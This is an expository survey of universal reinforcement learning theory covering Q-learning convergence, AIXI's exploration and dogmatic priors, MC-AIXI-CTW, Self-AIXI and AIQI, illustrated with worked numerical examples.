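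In *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Majeed and Hutter prove that Q-learning converges to Q* for a given grouping of histories into states, even if the transition probabilities depend on the whole history. They assume that Q* is exactly equal for all histories in a state, that rewards are bounded, and that the step sizes meet the usual conditions. They also assume that the agent can reach every state from every other under any policy, which ensures that it keeps visiting all the entries.

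The proof treats each update as a move towards an expected value, plus noise that averages zero. The expected value depends on the history, so each cycle has a different update rule. But Q* is a fixed point of all these rules, and applying any of them to the whole table would shrink its largest error to at most γ times its size, so the order of the rules doesn't matter. The condition on Q* is also necessary, because a table with one number per state and action can't represent two different values. Without the condition, the entries may still converge, but not to Q*.

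Majeed and Hutter test the theorem on the four observations above and on a task in which the agent has to enter a key. The chance that the environment accepts a correct key depends on how often it accepted keys before. In the starting state, the correct key always has the value 3. If the chance is 0.5, the key gives an immediate reward of 1.2 and leads to later rewards worth 1.8 after discounting. If the chance is 0.1, these amounts are 1.92 and 1.08. Q-learning found the right values in both tests, but Majeed and Hutter chose the rewards in the second test to cancel the effect of the history exactly, and few real tasks will have this property. They leave open whether a similar theorem holds when the values are only approximately equal, and note that Q-learning can diverge in some related cases.

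### Different action values to aim for

Q-learning estimates Q_μ*, the action values of the true environment. AIXI chooses the action that maximises Q_ξ*, the action values of its mixture. The two-cycle choice between S and R illustrates the difference. S gives a reward of 0.5, while R gives 1 in environment A and 0 in environment B. The prior for A is again 0.4.

If a Q-learning agent could play this game many times in A, its entries for the first cycle would approach 1.5 for S and 2 for R. In B they would approach 1 and 0.5. AIXI starts from 1.0 for S and 1.1 for R in both environments. These numbers are exactly the reward an agent with AIXI's beliefs can expect from each action. They are not meant as estimates of the true action values, and as a pair they are right for neither A nor B.

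Q_ξ* agrees with Q_μ* after R but still differs from it after S. Because ξ's predictions converge along the agent's actual history, AIXI learns the value of its own policy, but its values for actions it never takes can stay wrong forever.

Q_μ*, like the Q* of any single environment, assigns no value to information. But a Q-learning agent has to collect data to learn its table, and the table's entries don't indicate which actions would be most informative.

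### Exploration by chance and by calculation

Q-learning agents usually explore by taking some actions at random. With a small probability τ, the agent picks any action at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest Q-value. If τ is 0.1 and there are two actions, it takes the apparently worse one in 5% of cycles.

In environment B, each use of R loses 0.5 reward. The random explorer loses 0.025 per cycle on average for as long as τ stays the same, while AIXI tries R at most once. In environment A, the random explorer can do better than AIXI. With ten cycles left, AIXI tries R only if its prior for A exceeds 1/11. If the prior is 0.05, AIXI never tries R and earns 5 out of a possible 10, while the random explorer has about a 40% chance of discovering R within the ten cycles.

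Random actions are especially inefficient when a discovery requires many correct steps in a row. If an agent must choose correctly between two actions 20 times to reach a reward at the end of a corridor, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. AIXI can plan the entire walk if it assigns a high enough probability to a reward at the end.

Some methods fall between these extremes. Thompson sampling samples one environment according to the current weights and follows the best policy for it for one effective horizon. BayesExp normally acts like AIXI, but switches to an information-seeking policy whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold.

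Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared some of these agents in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles, averaging the results over 50 runs. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a hidden dispenser gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 in each cycle the agent spent there. The agent that approximated AIXI effectively stopped exploring after about 150 cycles. It explored more of the maze and collected more reward when its hypotheses left the layout and the number of dispensers open than when only the dispenser's location was unknown. In the latter case, it had nothing more to discover once it found the dispenser.

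Thompson sampling did worse than the approximation of AIXI. It would pick one possible location, go there and wait. The planner only looked six cycles ahead, so the agent could do nothing useful if the location was more than six steps away. Thompson sampling has the stronger long-run guarantee, but that evidently doesn't predict which agent will do better in a small maze with a limited planner.

### When AIXI's losses become negligible

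Hutter proved in 2002 that the best policy in ξ eventually performs as well as the best policy for the true environment, if some policy can do this in every environment of the class. He calls such policies self-optimising.

The proof is short if we measure performance by the average reward per cycle over a lifetime of m cycles. A policy's loss in an environment is the best possible average minus the average the policy achieves. AIXI maximises the weighted value over all environments, so no policy has a smaller weighted sum of losses. Suppose some policy's loss tends to 0 in every environment as m grows. Then its weighted sum tends to 0, and so does AIXI's. No loss is negative, so AIXI's loss in each environment also tends to 0. If the true environment has a weight of 0.001 and AIXI's weighted sum is 0.00001, AIXI's loss there is at most 0.01.

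In the example with S and R, a policy that tries R once and then continues with the better action is self-optimising, because it loses at most 0.5/m per cycle, so the theorem applies. The theorem's result agrees with the earlier threshold, since AIXI tries R when the prior for A is above 1/(m + 1), which falls below any positive prior if m is large enough.

With a fixed γ, however, an agent below the threshold takes S forever. This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose condition fails here. After any number of cycles with S, a policy still has to choose between S and R without knowing whether the environment is A or B. It loses a fixed share of the discounted value in B if it takes R, and a fixed share in A if it doesn't.

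The condition also fails for the class of all computable environments. This class includes, for example, two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, going left gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle and going right gives 0 forever. In the other, these rewards are swapped. No policy can do well in both. Hutter gives the class of ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can always get back to every state, as an example that meets the condition.

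### A prior that experience never corrects

In the class of all computable environments, a bad prior can permanently impair AIXI's behavior. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for almost any computable policy π, some "dogmatic" prior makes AIXI follow π.

Suppose π is the policy that always does nothing. We define an environment D that produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the agent first deviates from π, every reward in D is 0. A new prior puts weight 0.99 on D and 0.01 on the old mixture ξ. It is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some positive weight.

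If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and doing nothing has a normalised value of 0.3 in ξ, it also has a value of 0.3 in D, so following π is worth 0.3 overall. Deviating is worth 0 in D and at most 1 in ξ, so it is worth at most 0.01 · 1 = 0.01 overall, and the agent does nothing.

Experience doesn't change this, because as long as the agent follows π, each percept has the same probability under D as under ξ, so the two weights remain 0.99 and 0.01. The agent could discover that the threat is empty only by deviating from π. The argument works for any π whose value stays above 0.01, and we can lower this limit by giving D more weight.

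Leike's thesis concludes that measures of an agent's optimality or intelligence that depend on such a prior are entirely subjective. It also makes less significant the earlier result that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one, because every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments. If two policies choose differently after some history, there is a computable environment that rewards one choice and not the other, so neither policy can do at least as well as the other in every environment.

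### Why a deterministic policy can't explore enough

A better deterministic agent could not avoid these failures altogether. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap V_μ* − V_μ^π, measured along the agent's own history, tends to 0 in every environment μ of a class. In another 2011 paper, Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for the class of all computable environments.

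A simple version of the argument uses S and R again, with geometric discounting and normalised values. In environment B, S gives a reward of 0.5 and R gives 0. Whenever the agent takes R there, its value is at least (1 − γ)/2 below the optimal value. The gap can therefore tend to 0 only if the policy takes R finitely often. Let T be the last cycle in which it does so.

Consider an environment that is the same as B up to cycle T, but in which R gives a reward of 1 from then on. The agent's policy is deterministic, so it receives the same percepts and takes the same actions as in B. It therefore never takes R again, and its value stays at 0.5 although a value of 1 is possible.

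With γ = ½, the policy repeatedly falls short by at least ¼ in one of the two environments. Kim and Lee cite a version of the theorem that rules out every tolerance below ¼.

This particular argument need not apply to a random policy. If the agent takes R with probability 1/t in cycle t, the expected reward lost per cycle by exploring tends to 0. But the sum of these probabilities is infinite, so the agent will almost certainly keep trying R forever, and it will find out if R starts to yield reward.

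A weaker version of the criterion requires only that the average gap over time tend to 0, so occasional exploration is harmless even if each attempt loses a noticeable amount of reward. Aslanides and colleagues report that Thompson sampling and BayesExp meet this weaker criterion in general environments, but AIXI doesn't. An AIXI-like agent that has fallen below its threshold for trying R has a constant gap of 0.5 in environment A, so its average gap doesn't tend to 0.

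### What Bayes-optimality promises

AIXI is designed to maximise expected reward under its prior, not to succeed in every environment. It accepts failure in an unlikely environment if avoiding it would lose more expected reward in the others. With a prior of 0.05 for A and ten cycles, always taking S earns 5, while trying R first earns 0.05 · 10 + 0.95 · 4.5 = 4.775 on average. Forcing AIXI to explore here would therefore lower its expected reward under its own prior.

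Asymptotic optimality doesn't limit how much an agent can lose in its first million cycles. An agent can also ruin its prospects and still meet the criterion, because its policy is compared only with the best policy still available. Once the agent has destroyed everything of value, all policies earn 0, so the gap between its policy and the best one is also 0.

The reply is a sound defence of AIXI's definition, but the dogmatic prior shows its limits. The definition doesn't specify which universal machine to use, and the agent that always does nothing is also Bayes-optimal for its prior. To claim that AIXI would behave intelligently, we need to argue for a particular prior. In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues described weak asymptotic optimality as the only non-trivial criterion for general environments that doesn't depend on the choice of prior.

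### Irreversible mistakes

Q-learning's convergence guarantee doesn't depend on a prior. It covers the table's entries but not the rewards the agent earns while it learns, since the entries would converge even if the agent always acted at random.

Suppose the factory machine has a third setting, "overload", which gives a reward of 10 when the machine is good and then wrecks it permanently. A wrecked machine yields no reward, so the value of overloading is 10, compared with 25 for running. If τ is 0.03 and there are three actions, the agent has a 0.01 probability of overloading a good machine by chance each time it tries to use it. The machine's chance of surviving 500 such attempts is below 1%.

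The convergence theorem no longer applies after that, because the agent can't visit the other states again. The entry for overloading may be correct by then, but the agent has no machine left to use it on. The theorem applies again if the owner replaces every wrecked machine, but the agent then has to wreck infinitely many of them and lose 15 in discounted reward each time, a loss that doesn't matter in a simulator.

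A Bayes-optimal agent weighs the risk before it tries the new setting. Suppose the only alternative it considers is that overloading is harmless and yields 10 in every cycle, which would be worth 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. If b is the probability of this alternative, a first attempt is worth 50b + 10(1 − b). This exceeds 25 only if b is greater than 0.375. If b is lower, the agent leaves the setting alone and never finds out whether it was harmless. If the agent does try the setting, it may wreck its only machine in the first cycle.

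We can measure such losses by regret, the difference between the reward the best policy would have earned from the start and the reward the agent earns. For MDPs in which the agent can always return to every state, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* cites a bound by Auer and colleagues for an algorithm that learns a model. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret after t cycles grows no faster than dS√(At), where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and d is the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another. The regret per cycle therefore shrinks towards 0. An agent that has wrecked the machine can't return to its earlier states, so in that case d would be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing.

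The thesis extends the idea beyond MDPs. It proves that Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than time in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

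## How is the expectimax value approximated in practice?

No computer can evaluate AIXI's mixture over all programs or search its full tree of histories. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) replaced both with methods that run on an ordinary workstation. Its agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, predicts percepts by context tree weighting, a method from data compression. It plans with ρUCT, a search that samples possible futures at random instead of listing them all.

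### Context tree weighting in place of all programs

MC-AIXI-CTW encodes actions and percepts as bits and predicts each percept bit by bit. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. For example, a tree might distinguish three contexts by using only the last bit if that bit is 1, but the last two bits if it is 0.

For each context, the tree counts the zeros (a) and ones (b) that have followed it. It then assigns a probability of (b + ½)/(a + b + 1) to the next bit being 1. This is ½ without any data and 0.875 after three ones and no zeros.

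A tree's prior weight is 2^−Γ, where Γ is the length of a code for the tree's shape. The code has a 1 for every split and a 0 for every context shorter than the maximum depth D. With D = 3, the tree above has the code 10100 and a weight of 1/32. Simple trees therefore get more weight, much as short programs do in ξ.

With D = 1 there are only two trees, one that ignores the previous bit and one that uses it, and each has a weight of ½. Suppose the first bit is 0, which serves only as context, and the next bits are 1, 0, 1, 0. The tree that ignores the previous bit gives these four bits a probability of 3/128, and the other gives them 18/128. By Bayes' rule, the second tree now has a weight of 6/7. It gives a probability of 5/6 that the next bit is 1, and the first tree gives ½, so the mixture gives about 0.79.

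At depth 5 there are already 458,330 trees, and Veness and colleagues used depths of 32 to 96. Context tree weighting avoids listing them. It keeps one full tree of counts and computes a probability P for each node from the nodes below it:

P(node) = ½ · P(bits seen here, without a split) + ½ · P(left child) · P(right child)

At the maximum depth D, a node's formula has only the term for not splitting. Multiplying out the products turns the root's formula into a sum with one term for every possible tree, weighted by that tree's prior. This sum is exactly the Bayesian mixture, but a new bit affects only the D + 1 nodes on one path.

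As in ξ, actions serve as context but are not predicted. The agent uses a separate context tree for each bit of the percept, or 21 trees for noughts and crosses. The trees' probabilities always sum to one, so the two definitions of value that can differ for AIXI give the same result here.

Veness and colleagues prove that, if D is large enough, the mixture learns any environment with fixed rules in which the next percept depends only on a limited number of recent cycles. The total squared prediction error then grows only logarithmically with time. But this class of environments is far smaller than AIXI's. AIXI's mixture can learn that the factory machine alternates between 100 cycles of fast wear and 100 of slow wear. If each cycle takes five bits, a context of 96 bits covers only about 19 cycles, so a suffix tree can at best estimate from recent wear which period the machine is in.

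### One simulation of ρUCT

To choose an action, ρUCT runs many simulations from the current history h and builds part of the expectimax tree in memory. For each action a it has tried after h, it stores the average return V̂(ha) and the number of tries T(ha). T(h) is the number of visits to h.

Each simulation begins with selection. At a history already in the tree, the search first tries any untried actions. After that, it takes the action with the highest score

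V̂(ha) / (m(β − α)) + C √(ln T(h) / T(ha))

where m is the number of cycles left to the search horizon, rewards lie between α and β, and C is a constant. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried.

In the two-cycle choice between S and R, S gives a reward of 0.5, while R gives 1 in environment A and 0 in B, and the prior for A is 0.4. Suppose the search has sampled S six times, with an average return of 1.0, and R twice, with an average of 0.5 because the model happened to produce a reward of 0 both times. With C = 0.7, S scores 0.50 + 0.41 = 0.91 and R scores 0.25 + 0.71 = 0.96, so the search samples R again.

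The model now generates a percept at random from its own predictions. Suppose it produces a reward of 1, which has a probability of 0.4. The tree doesn't contain this history yet, so the search adds it, a step called expansion. The simulation then continues with random actions until it reaches the horizon. If the random action is S, the total return is 1.5.

Finally, the search updates the averages along the path. The average for R becomes (0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5)/3 = 0.83.

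During the simulation, the model learns from the imagined percepts as if they were real, so its weights change along the path as expectimax requires. The search can therefore account for the value of information, as long as the information increases reward before the horizon. After the simulation, the program reverses these updates.

At first, random continuations make S look better than R. If the second action were always random, S would average 0.95 and R 0.85, although their correct values are 1.0 and 1.1. As the tree grows, the search also selects the second action by its score, and it takes R more and more often after a reward of 1. The averages then approach the correct values, even though the update never takes a maximum.

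For a suitable constant C, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved this convergence for MDPs with a finite horizon. Veness and colleagues apply the proof to general environments by treating histories as states. The proof carries over because the expectimax equation is then a Bellman equation.

V̂(ha) is thus a Monte Carlo estimate of the action value Q*(h,a) in the agent's model. Unlike the entries of a Q-table, these estimates are temporary. After the agent acts and receives a real percept, it can keep the branch for the history that occurred, but it deletes the rest. The simplest version clears the whole tree.

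### The experiments of 2010

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small tasks and a version of Pacman. In Tiger, for example, the agent faces two doors. Opening the door with gold behind it gives a reward of 10, and opening the door with a tiger behind it gives a reward of -100. Listening gives a reward of -1 and reveals the tiger's correct location 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the agent starts seated on a chair and the gold is worth 30. Listening is informative only while the agent is seated, but it has to stand up before it can open a door.

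The agent first gathered experience, partly through random actions. Its average reward per cycle was then measured over 5,000 cycles without random exploration. The table gives the resources it needed for nearly optimal play. The last column is for a simpler planner that tries each first action many times, follows it with random actions, and builds no tree.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Search time per action | Reward with ρUCT | Reward with simpler planner |
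|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
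| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The tree search made a large difference only in Extended Tiger. A random action after standing up often opens the wrong door, so the simpler planner gives standing up a low value and scores close to the −1 per cycle that an agent would get by listening forever. The two planners performed about equally well in most of the other tasks, and "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" suggests that these tasks may depend more on an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead.

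Veness and colleagues also compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two earlier agents that learn from histories. U-Tree groups histories into states and splits a state when a statistical test finds that its histories lead to different rewards. Active-LZ combines a prediction method from data compression with dynamic programming. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on all the small tasks used in the comparison. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and U-Tree did well on most tasks but took up to two days for 50,000 cycles. U-Tree had no public version, so its results depend partly on how Veness and colleagues implemented it. Both earlier agents usually needed less computation per action, because they store values instead of searching.

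Pacman was much harder, with about 10^60 possible states, and the agent observed only 16 bits at a time. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors.

These results show that an agent can learn a model from raw histories and plan well with it, without being told what the states are. They are much weaker evidence about AIXI itself. Veness and colleagues chose the bit encoding, context depth and search horizon (between 2 and 12 cycles) for each task. Exploration also came largely from random actions. In Tiger, the probability of a random action started at 99% and took about 46,000 cycles to fall below 1%. AIXI has no rule for taking random actions, but Veness and colleagues explain that planning over the agent's whole remaining life would take too much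 computation. They also considered it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

### Richer models

In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) kept the basic design but replaced the most recent bits with answers to yes-or-no questions about the whole history, such as whether the observed infection rate is above a certain level. The agent first selects questions that help predict rewards, and the answers define the states of a small MDP. Because these states recur, the search can keep its value estimates for the agent's whole life and needs far fewer simulations per action. This makes the estimates more like a Q-table, although they still come from simulations.

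The main test was a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 links. The agent had eleven actions: doing nothing, or quarantining or vaccinating various groups. It started with 1,489 candidate questions. U-Tree and another method that splits states didn't improve at all, while the new agent learned to end epidemics. It quarantined almost constantly when vaccines were weak and mostly vaccinated when they were strong. But it never learned that vaccinating someone more than twice was useless, because none of the questions covered this. The agent failed to improve when the questions were selected with a standard method, so its success depended largely on how they were selected.

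In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) describe an agent that can receive new models while it runs. Each model's weight depends on how well it has predicted rewards. The agent searches each model separately and takes the action with the highest weighted sum of action values.

This resembles the averaging of separate Q* values, which led to S instead of R in the earlier example because it leaves out the value of learning from an action which model is right. Yang-Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's value estimates approach those of the best available sequence of models, if that sequence generates the percepts and doesn't switch models too often. This result concerns the accuracy of the estimates and doesn't show that the agent explores well.

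In the experiments, a program stood in for the human expert. Every 4,000 steps it replaced the lowest-weighted model with a new one, and the new models contained more and more useful questions. Over five runs, the agent did far better than the state-splitting methods in the epidemic problem and a small taxi task. In rock-paper-scissors it was less stable than U-Tree but eventually played optimally. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adapts this design to several agents, each of which submits its weighted values to a common protocol instead of taking its own best action.

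### When the model is wrong where the planner looks

Context tree weighting computes its mixture exactly. A neural network trained to imitate a mixture only approximates it, and its errors may be concentrated in situations that its training data rarely covered. Planning makes this worse, because the planner tends to choose actions whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose a network learned about the factory machine from owners who never overloaded it. Its training data would not constrain its predictions about overloading, and if it predicted a high reward, the planner would overload the machine.

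Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, works out how much damage this can do. Let η be the network's average excess prediction loss over an episode, in bits, compared with the ideal mixture on the training data. For any c, let δ be the probability that the agent enters a branch it reaches more than c times as often as the training policy did. For returns between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's value is at most

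δ + √(c η ln 2 / 2)

With η = 0.001, c = 10 and δ = 0.02, the bound is about 0.08. Better training can reduce η, but δ stays the same unless the training data cover more of what the agent will do. Suwandi proves that neither term can be left out. The bound applies to the average over the mixture, so errors in a single environment can be much larger if its prior weight is small.

### Search with a stored value function

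MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, also plans by tree search in a learned model. It learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without access to their rules. Its neural network predicts rewards, the value of a position and the probabilities of good actions. When the search reaches a new position, it uses the network's predicted value instead of continuing with random actions.

The choice between S and R shows this advantage. If the agent already knew that one more cycle is worth 1 after a reward of 1 from R, and 0.5 in the other two cases, it would need to look only one cycle ahead to get the correct values of 1.0 and 1.1. Veness and colleagues had tried a modest step in this direction by training a predictor on the actions their search chose and using it in place of random continuations, which clearly improved results in the cheese maze.

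MuZero also trains its network on the results of its searches, so what it computes for one position can help with similar ones later. MC-AIXI-CTW keeps its learned model of the environment but must recompute values once its search tree is discarded. But MuZero doesn't maintain a Bayesian mixture of possible environments. It explores by adding randomness to its choices, whereas expectimax over a mixture can calculate the value of an experiment.

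## Can learned action values replace AIXI's planning?

MuZero stores values in a network but still searches before every move. Two idealised agents, Self-AIXI and AIQI, do not search. Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's mixture of environments ξ but predicts its own later actions instead of planning them. AIQI has no mixture of environments and predicts its returns directly. Under certain conditions, both agents come close to AIXI's value in the limit.

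### Self-AIXI's forecast of its own actions

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent with two mixtures. One is ξ. The other, ζ, is a mixture of policies π with weights ω_π:

ζ(a|h) = Σ_π ω_π(h) π(a|h)

Self-AIXI treats its own actions as data. After each action, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, just as it updates ξ after each percept.

Q_ξ^ζ(h,a) is the expected return in ξ if the agent takes action a now and ζ chooses all later actions. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q_ξ^ζ(h,a). AIXI instead maximises Q_ξ*(h,a), the expected return in ξ if the agent takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards.

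This is one step of policy improvement, a standard procedure in reinforcement learning. We evaluate a policy, then choose the action that would be best if we followed that policy afterwards. Self-AIXI then updates ζ's predictions using the improved action, so the next evaluation starts from a better policy.

Take the two-cycle choice between S, which pays 0.5, and R, which pays 1 in environment A and 0 in B, with a prior of 0.4 for A. Let q be the probability that ζ gives to the better action in the second cycle, whatever happened in the first. Then

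Q_ξ^ζ(S) = 0.9 + 0.1q

Q_ξ^ζ(R) = 0.6 + 0.5q

| q | S | R | Self-AIXI's first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 | S |
| 0.75 | 0.975 | 0.975 | Either |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | R |

With q = 1, the values equal AIXI's. With q = 0.5, Self-AIXI starts with S, whereas AIXI would start with R. Learning from R helps only if the agent then acts on what it learned, and ζ doesn't yet predict that it will. The two agents can therefore behave differently early on even with the same ξ.

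Self-AIXI still averages over all possible futures, and its full tree has as many paths as AIXI's. But it maximizes only over the current action, so we could estimate Q_ξ^ζ by simulating ζ in ξ many times, without searching for the best later actions.

### Why the improvements should add up

Suppose that ζ includes Self-AIXI's own policy, π_S, with some positive weight. By the usual argument for Bayesian mixtures, ζ then learns to predict the agent's actions. Since the agent always takes the action with the highest Q_ξ^ζ, the average over ζ's predicted actions gets close to the maximum:

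max_a Q_ξ^ζ(h,a) − V_ξ^ζ(h) → 0 in expectation

If this difference were 0 at every possible history, V_ξ^ζ would satisfy Bellman's equation for the best policy and so would equal V_ξ*. But ζ learns only from the histories that actually occur.

The proof that the difference shrinks contains a mistake, though a harmless one. Catt and colleagues state that

V_ξ^{π_S}(h) = max_a Q_ξ^ζ(h,a)

The left-hand side is the value of following Self-AIXI in every cycle, and the right-hand side is the value of taking Self-AIXI's action once and then following ζ. In the example with q = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.95, while the left-hand side is 1.0 because Self-AIXI would take S in both cycles.

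We can repair the step by replacing the equals sign with "≥". Self-AIXI's action is at least as good as ζ's average action at every history, so continuing to follow Self-AIXI can't be worse than switching to ζ after one cycle. The proof only needs an upper bound on max_a Q_ξ^ζ − V_ξ^ζ, and the inequality gives the bound V_ξ^{π_S} − V_ξ^ζ, which tends to 0 as ζ's predictions approach the agent's behaviour.

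### The "sensible off-policy" condition

To get from a small one-step difference to a nearly optimal policy, Catt and colleagues assume that π_S is "sensible off-policy". Let Δ(h) = V_ξ*(h) − V_ξ^ζ(h) be the shortfall at history h. The assumption compares the expected shortfall after the worst possible next action with the expected shortfall after the agent's own action. From some time on, it requires

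shortfall after the worst action ≤ (1 + α) × shortfall after the agent's action, with 1 + α < 1/γ

By Bellman's equation, the current shortfall is at most the one-step difference plus γ times the shortfall after the worst action. If the one-step difference is below β, the expected shortfall is below β/(1 − γ(1 + α)). With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, this bound is about 18β, which tends to 0 as β does.

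Their main theorem follows. If the mixture ζ includes π_S and the off-policy condition holds, then for every environment μ in the class,

expected V_ξ*(h) − V_ξ^{π_S}(h) → 0

where h is a history that Self-AIXI produces in μ. The step from ξ to μ uses the prior weight. If μ has a weight of 0.001, the expected shortfall in μ is at most 1,000 times the expected shortfall in ξ, which still tends to 0.

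These are values in ξ. For the agents' actual values in μ to agree as well, ξ must learn to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI's policy took over. Catt and colleagues also prove that Self-AIXI, like AIXI, is self-optimising if some policy is. Their proof requires ζ to be nearly as good as the self-optimising policies, and they haven't found an interesting class where all the assumptions hold.

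They conjecture that the off-policy condition holds except in some exotic cases. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion" and gives a counterexample called "sink or swim". An agent on an island could swim to a better one, but it isn't certain that it would swim rather than sink after jumping into the water.

For example, suppose staying gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle and jumping gives 0. After the jump, swimming gives 1 per cycle for ever, sinking gives 0 for ever, and γ is 0.9. If ζ assigns equal probability to swimming and sinking, jumping is worth 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stays. It would certainly swim if it were in the water, since swimming is worth 1 and sinking 0. The best plan, jumping and then swimming, is worth 0.9, but the agent gets 0.5 per cycle for ever.

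The shortfall is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 after staying and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after jumping. The condition fails because it requires the shortfall after jumping to be below 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44.

Giving π_S a large weight in ζ doesn't help. π_S never jumps, so a jump would eliminate it by Bayes' rule, and the prediction of what happens in the water comes entirely from other policies. (Catt and colleagues' formula for Q_ξ^ζ uses the policies' weights before the action, which would avoid this problem. But ζ then fails to satisfy the Bellman equation that their proof relies on.)

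Wyeth proposed a replacement theorem stating that an agent is nearly optimal if it trusts itself enough. He later noted that the proof fails because the agent may underestimate the values of actions it doesn't take.

An agent can also have good reason to doubt its own future actions. Wyeth discusses a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into such a room, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it tends to misbehave there and avoid the room.

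Self-AIXI updates its two mixtures separately, so its actions aren't direct evidence about the environment. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* predict actions and percepts with one joint mixture, so their actions can be. If two identical agents of this kind play a prisoner's dilemma, each can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate. Cooperation can then have the higher action value, even though defecting would earn more reward if the other player's choice were fixed.

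### Five tests of a self-model

Catt and colleagues also tested the idea with MC-AIXI-CTW. In their version, a second context tree model predicts the agent's own actions, and these predictions replace the random actions beyond the search tree.

The original agent and the new version each ran once for 10,000 cycles in each of five tasks, with 500 simulations per decision. The probability of a random action started at 20% and fell by 0.1% of its value each cycle. The table gives the average reward over the last 2,000 cycles:

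| Task | Random continuations | Predicted own actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

The self-model helped clearly in the first three tasks, and Catt and colleagues report no significant difference in the other two. In the grid, it reached the score that the original agent had achieved in 2010 with more experience. In Tiger, its score is still less than half that of 2010. (The scores for Kuhn poker are evidently on a different scale from the earlier ones.)

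With only one run per task, we can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. Both agents still use tree search, so the experiment shows that a self-model can make search more efficient, but not that it can replace search.

### Predicting returns by compression

An agent can also learn values by predicting returns directly. Joel Veness and others did this in 2015 with Compress and Control, an algorithm that uses a data compressor to estimate values. A good compressor uses about n bits to encode something that has probability 2^−n, so we can convert its code lengths into probabilities. The algorithm models how likely each state is given each return, then applies Bayes' rule to find the probability of each return in the current state.

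Suppose an action has led to returns of 0 and 1 equally often. The current state takes 10 bits to encode with a model of the states that preceded a return of 1, and 12 bits with a model of the states that preceded a return of 0. The odds in favour of a return of 1 are then 2^−10 to 2^−12, or 4 to 1, so the estimated value is 0.8.

In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) combined the algorithm with a method that uses large language models to translate different sets of actions into a common one. He showed that the estimates are consistent in this setting, meaning they approach the policy's true value as the data grow. This result concerns policy evaluation and doesn't show that an agent using the estimates would become optimal. According to Kim and Lee, the analysis of Compress and Control covers only fully observable MDPs.

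### How AIQI chooses an action

Kim and Lee extend return prediction to general environments. Their agent is called AIQI, for "Universal AI with Q-Induction", and they present it as the first model-free agent with a proof of asymptotic ε-optimality in such environments. It uses the normalised return, which lies between 0 and 1, and cuts it off after H cycles:

R_{t,H} = (1 − γ)(r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^{H−1}r_{t+H−1})

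It then rounds this number down to a multiple of 1/M to get the discretised return z_t. If γ = ½, H = 3, M = 4 and the rewards are 1, 0 and 1, then R_{t,H} is ½(1 + ¼) = 0.625, so z_t is 0.5. The rounding error is below 1/M, and ignoring the rewards after H cycles changes the return by at most γ^H.

To learn from past returns, AIQI inserts them into its history. It can't insert one in every cycle, because the return z_t depends on rewards up to cycle t + H − 1. AIQI therefore inserts a return only every N cycles, where N is at least H. With H = N = 3, the agent in cycle 10 uses the returns for cycles 7, 4 and 1. The latest return depends on the rewards in cycles 7, 8 and 9, which the agent already knows. In cycle 11 it uses the returns for cycles 8, 5 and 2. There are N such sequences, each with its own predictor, and the agent uses the predictors in rotation.

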